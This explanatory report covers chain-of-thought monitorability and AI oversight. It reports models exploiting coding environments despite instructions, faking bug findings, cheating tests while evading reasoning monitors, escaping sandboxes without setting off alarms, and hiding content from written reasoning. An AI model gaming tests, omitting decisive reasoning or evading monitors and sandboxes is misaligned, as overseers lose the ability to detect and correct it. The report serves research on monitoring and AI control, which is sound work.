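A model's written reasoning can stop matching its behaviour even without a penalty aimed at the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them. The models learned to do so anyway. Their reasoning matched the hacking in a run without a KL penalty, but not in a run with one. The KL penalty may have kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, while the reward changed what the model did. With only one run of each kind, this evidence is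 tentative.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Cheng notes that Gemini models tend to have more of this control than OpenAI's, so the size of Google's effect may not carry over to other models.

### Training on reflections that the model never writes

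A penalty on reasoning can change what a model writes while leaving its behaviour as bad as before. In July 2026, Anthropic instead tried to change a model's behaviour by training it on text that it would not write in use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls this counterfactual reflection training. The method is based on the idea that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, so changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it acts without interruption.

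Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They took 10,000 task prompts from Anthropic's reinforcement learning, let the model start on each task, and stopped it at a random turn. In some cases it had already done something wrong, such as making a function return a fixed value to silence a failing test.
2. They added a question, such as what the most honest thing to do now would be.
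3. They showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. Only the words of the reflection counted towards the training loss.

The model was never asked for a reflection in the tests, and it never wrote one. In the first test, it continued from 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one by editing the code. It then had to summarise its progress. In the second, it played 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive, such as by exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. A language model graded five responses per case on a scale from 0 for openness to 1 for full deception.

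The researchers then used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a hidden state makes a model more likely to write, to see what the training had changed. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher in the trained model while it was still reading the test prompts. The researchers then suppressed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second, in both the original and the trained model. The table gives the average scores, where lower is more honest.

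| Test | Original | Original, directions suppressed | Trained | Trained, directions suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, suppression removed most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged. The training therefore seems to have worked there mainly through the representations it added.

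Suppression undid less of the gain in the second test. Suppressing the directions raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the original model's by 0.10, so some of the increase probably had nothing to do with the training. With suppression in both models, the trained one still scored 0.25 lower than the original, compared with 0.33 lower without it. Most of the improvement must have come from words missing from the list or from changes the lens doesn't capture.

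The training also exposed the model to thousands of passages about ethical conduct, which might have made it more honest even if the reflections had not been matched to their tasks. Researchers could test this by training another copy on the same reflections, shuffled among the tasks. If that copy improved just as much, the general subject of the reflections would explain the gain better than what the model would have said at a particular moment.

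## What discarded reasoning means for human oversight

AI companies often use one model to watch another. The monitor reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can stop the agent before it does harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

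The case for relying on written reasoning has three premises:

1. A task hard enough to be dangerous requires written steps.
2. The overseer sees the text that the model used.
3. Once software removes text from the record, that text no longer affects the model.

If all three were true, a dangerous plan would have to appear in the text the overseer reads, but the overseer would still have to recognise it.

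### Whether dangerous tasks need written steps

The best-known argument for the first premise is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about forty researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The paper argues that the number of layers in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, limits how many steps it can take without writing them down, so a longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. Models also learn from human writing, so by default people can understand what they write. The most severe harms, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's computers unnoticed, probably take careful planning, which would leave text that people could read.

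Korbak and colleagues distinguish between models that need to write out their reasoning and models that only tend to. A model has to write out some of its reasoning if it can't do the task silently, but a model that only tends to do so could stop. Monitors have caught models writing "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", but it is unclear how often those models needed to write anything. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the model's activations.

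In practice, reading the reasoning helps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that it can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores monitors with a measure called g-mean2:

> g-mean2 = share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags × share of harmless behaviour that it lets pass

A monitor that flags 80 percent of misbehaviour and leaves 90 percent of harmless behaviour unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Guan, Wang and colleagues released the code for this measure and most of the test data in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so other developers can use it.

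The outlook worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI found models' reasoning generally easy to interpret and monitor. By November, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. One cause is better training on ordinary text, which lowers a model's perplexity:

> perplexity = exp(−average log P(next token))

A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link and asks all the leading companies to publish such evidence for their own models. If the link holds, companies can't easily keep models from doing more without written reasoning, because lowering perplexity is the main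 goal of pretraining.

Some changes in architecture have the same effect. According to a news report that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers as Huginn does. A model that ran through its 80 layers four times for each token could take up to 320 unwritten steps in a row instead of 80. The argument from the transformer's design would still apply, but only to much harder tasks.

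Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both worked on the 2025 paper but disagreed in public about Astra. Greenblatt wrote that it seemed to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", and called this extremely concerning. Pachocki wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". When TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) covered the exchange in September, OpenAI had not confirmed reports that it had deliberately accepted less visible reasoning for better performance.

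In tests AISI published in December, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take the student about 6 minutes (凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these tests (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

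These results don't measure how much harm a model could do without written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers who rely on written reasoning must show that their models can't cause a catastrophe without it. Mathematics problems test this ability only indirectly. An agent also writes commands and reads their output, and this text can carry intermediate results from one step to the next, as reasoning does. An agent might therefore carry out a long plan without written reasoning, although people could still inspect its commands.

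AISI tested a monitor that sees only those commands by having models try to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach and do. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for a newer model that AISI calls DERWENT. These figures leave out refusals, which made up 64 percent of Mythos's runs. If Mythos refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so difficult escapes are still easier to catch, even for an overseer who can't read the reasoning.

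Models may also leave the important part out of the reasoning they write. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when AISI tells them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures on how often models leave content out without instructions. OpenAI's November 2026 system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

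This ability can go unnoticed if nobody tests for it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, but that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

A model's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer, even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models omitted real influences, justified their decisions afterwards, or failed to mention reward hacks. The accidental penalty at Google made unmentioned reward hacks more common.

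Anwar and colleagues also measured how often the written steps changed the answer. They cut each trace at successive points, sampled continuations from each point, and looked for a passage that shifted the probability of the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On science questions from GPQA Diamond, 41.9 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's traces contained at least one such passage. On ethical judgements with two possible answers, only 15 percent of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's traces did, rising to 24 percent when the prompt contained a cue favouring one answer.

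The other traces may still have been useful. Eight passages that each add 9 points would raise the probability of an answer by 72 points, but none would count. The low figure for ethical judgements does fit Cox and colleagues' finding that a probe could predict similar judgements before the reasoning began.

Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Reasoning doesn't have to be fully faithful to be useful to a monitor, but it does have to contain information about what the model will do. Suppose a model decides to fake a test result before it writes anything, then writes "I'll return the expected value". The sentence didn't cause the decision, but an overseer who reads it can see what the model is about to do.

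Anwar and colleagues turned this requirement into a training reward. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of reasoning, each followed by an output:

> reward = [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average P(output | each chain of reasoning))] ÷ length of the output

Suppose there are four chains of reasoning, and an output has a probability of 0.6 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the part in brackets is log(0.6 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.88. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reasoning would carry no information about it and the reward would be zero. A second term penalises changes in which outputs follow from a given chain of reasoning, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

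In one experiment, researchers trained a small coding model to pass the visible tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. The table shows what the monitor caught after different kinds of further training. The last column is g-mean2, calculated from the average rates.

| Further training | Solutions that cheat | Cheating solutions flagged | Other solutions flagged | g-mean2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
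| None | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.04 |
| Reward for informative reasoning | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

The reasoning was about equally long in the last two rows, so length explains little of the improvement. The share of all solutions in which the model cheated without being caught fell from about 85 to 17 percent, mostly because it cheated less. But the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the remaining cheats.

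The reward could have taught the model just to copy its answer into its reasoning. When the researchers removed such copies, the monitor did almost as well. The method also uses no monitor during training, so the model can't learn to fool a particular one, which is a danger of training on written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues haven't yet shown that the gains last after further training or hold when a model actively tries to evade its monitors.

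### Who gets to read the reasoning

The second premise holds only for some overseers. A company that runs a model can have its own monitors read the full reasoning. Under the provider rules described earlier, developers who build on the leading closed models get a summary, an encrypted copy or both. Their users see at most what the developers pass on.

A summary of a model's reasoning is hard to check without the original. In one example in OpenAI's developer guide, a user asks for the capital of France. According to the summary, the model considered adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known, then decided to keep the answer brief. It replied, "The capital of France is Paris." The summary seems to describe an abandoned branch of reasoning, but the reader can't tell whether the model wrote that branch or the summariser expanded it from a few words. Developers are told how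 many reasoning tokens the model generated. In another example, reasoning made up 1,024 of the 1,186 generated tokens, or 86 percent.

Anthropic says that summaries of a model's reasoning preserve the key ideas while preventing misuse, such as distillation. It says the main benefit of leaving out the summary is that the answer starts to appear sooner. Its interface may also withhold parts of the reasoning for safety and return them with no readable text. A developer investigating an incident may therefore have the least text to examine where the reasoning was most sensitive.

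Korbak and colleagues also give a safety argument for not showing reasoning to the public. They warn that if users could read it, companies would face pressure to train models to produce reasoning that looks safe, so as to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. The reasoning might then stop reflecting what the model does. They make no recommendation either way, because users who can read the reasoning can also report problems.

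Critics worry more about reasoning that nobody can read. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) objects to techniques that make models reveal less of their thinking, and argues that better monitoring might have prevented a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that we must not weaken our ability to scrutinise AI in order to make it more capable.

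This criticism applies only partly to encryption, because the provider can still read encrypted reasoning. Reasoning that a model never writes is hidden even from the provider. But encryption forces outsiders to trust the provider's account. Providers could instead show the full text to independent auditors and keep it from customers and competitors. That would prevent most copying and create less pressure to make the reasoning look good than publishing it would.

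Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. According to TNW, the report must contain five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If those samples don't include the model's reasoning, they won't show what a monitor could have read.

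### What a log has to contain

The third premise fails in several cases described earlier. Stale caches let a deleted branch determine an agent's action, mementos carried information from blocks that software had removed, and encrypted reasoning can still contain a password that a developer has deleted from the conversation. A transcript of the remaining text may therefore omit information that the model acted on.

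Suppose a purchasing agent pays the wrong supplier. The transcript shows an order, a search and the payment, and nothing in it mentions that supplier before the payment. To find out what happened, an investigator needs the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full input to each request, including the raw reasoning | A summary or an empty field doesn't show what the model read |
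| Every deletion: what went, when, and what the model had already written after it | The deleted text may have shaped the text that stayed |
| Where the cache came from: which text was in view when the model computed each stretch of vectors, and every later edit or recomputation | Two sessions with the same text can act differently if their caches differ |
| The exact model version, number format and serving software | Different weights give different hidden states, and rounding can change a close choice |
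| Any reasoning that the provider's software dropped or ignored | The developer may have sent text that the model never received |

In this case, the investigator might find in the log that the agent had considered the supplier in a branch that the software later deleted, and that the branch's vectors had stayed in the cache. The investigator could then replay the payment decision many times with the original cache and many times with one rebuilt from the remaining text. If the agent often chose the wrong supplier with the original cache but hardly ever with the rebuilt one, the deleted branch would be the likely cause.

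Providers don't have to store the cache itself, because they can rebuild it from a log of the tokens and the order in which the software processed, deleted and recomputed them. For a 30,000-token session, Llama-3-70B's cache takes up about 9.8 gigabytes, while the text takes up roughly 120 kilobytes. Rebuilding the cache also requires the same weights, so the provider has to keep old versions of the model for as long as investigators might need them.

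A developer usually can't keep such a log alone. If a developer switches Claude's thinking on or off partway through a turn, Anthropic's interface disables thinking for that request without giving an error, and may also remove earlier reasoning. OpenAI's guide from the time of GPT-5.5 says that its systems ignore reasoning items that aren't relevant to the developer's functions. In both cases, the developer's copy of the request can contain reasoning that the model didn't receive.

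For privacy, some organisations have OpenAI keep none of their data and store the encrypted reasoning themselves. They can't read it, and OpenAI presumably no longer has a copy, so an investigator would need both to cooperate. A complete log preserves passwords and personal data that someone meant to delete, so access to it has to be restricted.

A log can also be too long to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents generated almost 13 million tokens. One person would need about 650 hours to read that much, assuming three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. The paper's software uses language models to label what the agents were doing and puts the labels on a timeline. Reviewers can check each label against the turns it came from.

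### What reading activations can add

A company that can record a model's activations has a second source of evidence. Anwar and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They cut off its reasoning about potentially harmful requests at different points and predicted whether the response would be unsafe. One predictor was a language model that read the question and the reasoning so far, and the other was a probe on the activation at the last token. The table gives each predictor's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe responses, before and after the training for informative reasoning. Guessing would score 50 percent.

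| Test | Text monitor, before | Probe, before | Text monitor, after | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 74.1% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 68.5% | 69.8% | 73.6% |

The probe did better than the text monitor in every comparison, but it had been trained on labelled examples, so its advantage may have come from the labels rather than from information missing from the text. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. Training the model to write more informative reasoning helped about as much as monitoring activations instead of text, though in two of the tests it also changed how often the model gave unsafe responses.

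Even a much better probe couldn't reliably identify harmful actions by itself. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a probe flags 80 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it would flag 80 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be real. The probe could still be used to select actions for a slower and more expensive check. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can also be useful where the model can easily try again.

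Tools such as the Jacobian lens can suggest what to look for, but they miss things, so a model can still be unsafe when its readout contains nothing suspicious. The roadmap for safety cases proposes training another model to translate unintelligible reasoning into text. Natural language autoencoders already do something similar with activations, but an overseer couldn't rely on any single sentence they produce.

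Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says the company expects to turn next to AI control if it can no longer monitor written reasoning. AI control means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against its developers, partly by monitoring its actions. Since an action monitor missed many of the escapes in AISI's weakest sandbox, a probe could be a useful second check there. Researchers could test this by running both on the same attempts and counting the escapes that only the probe catches.
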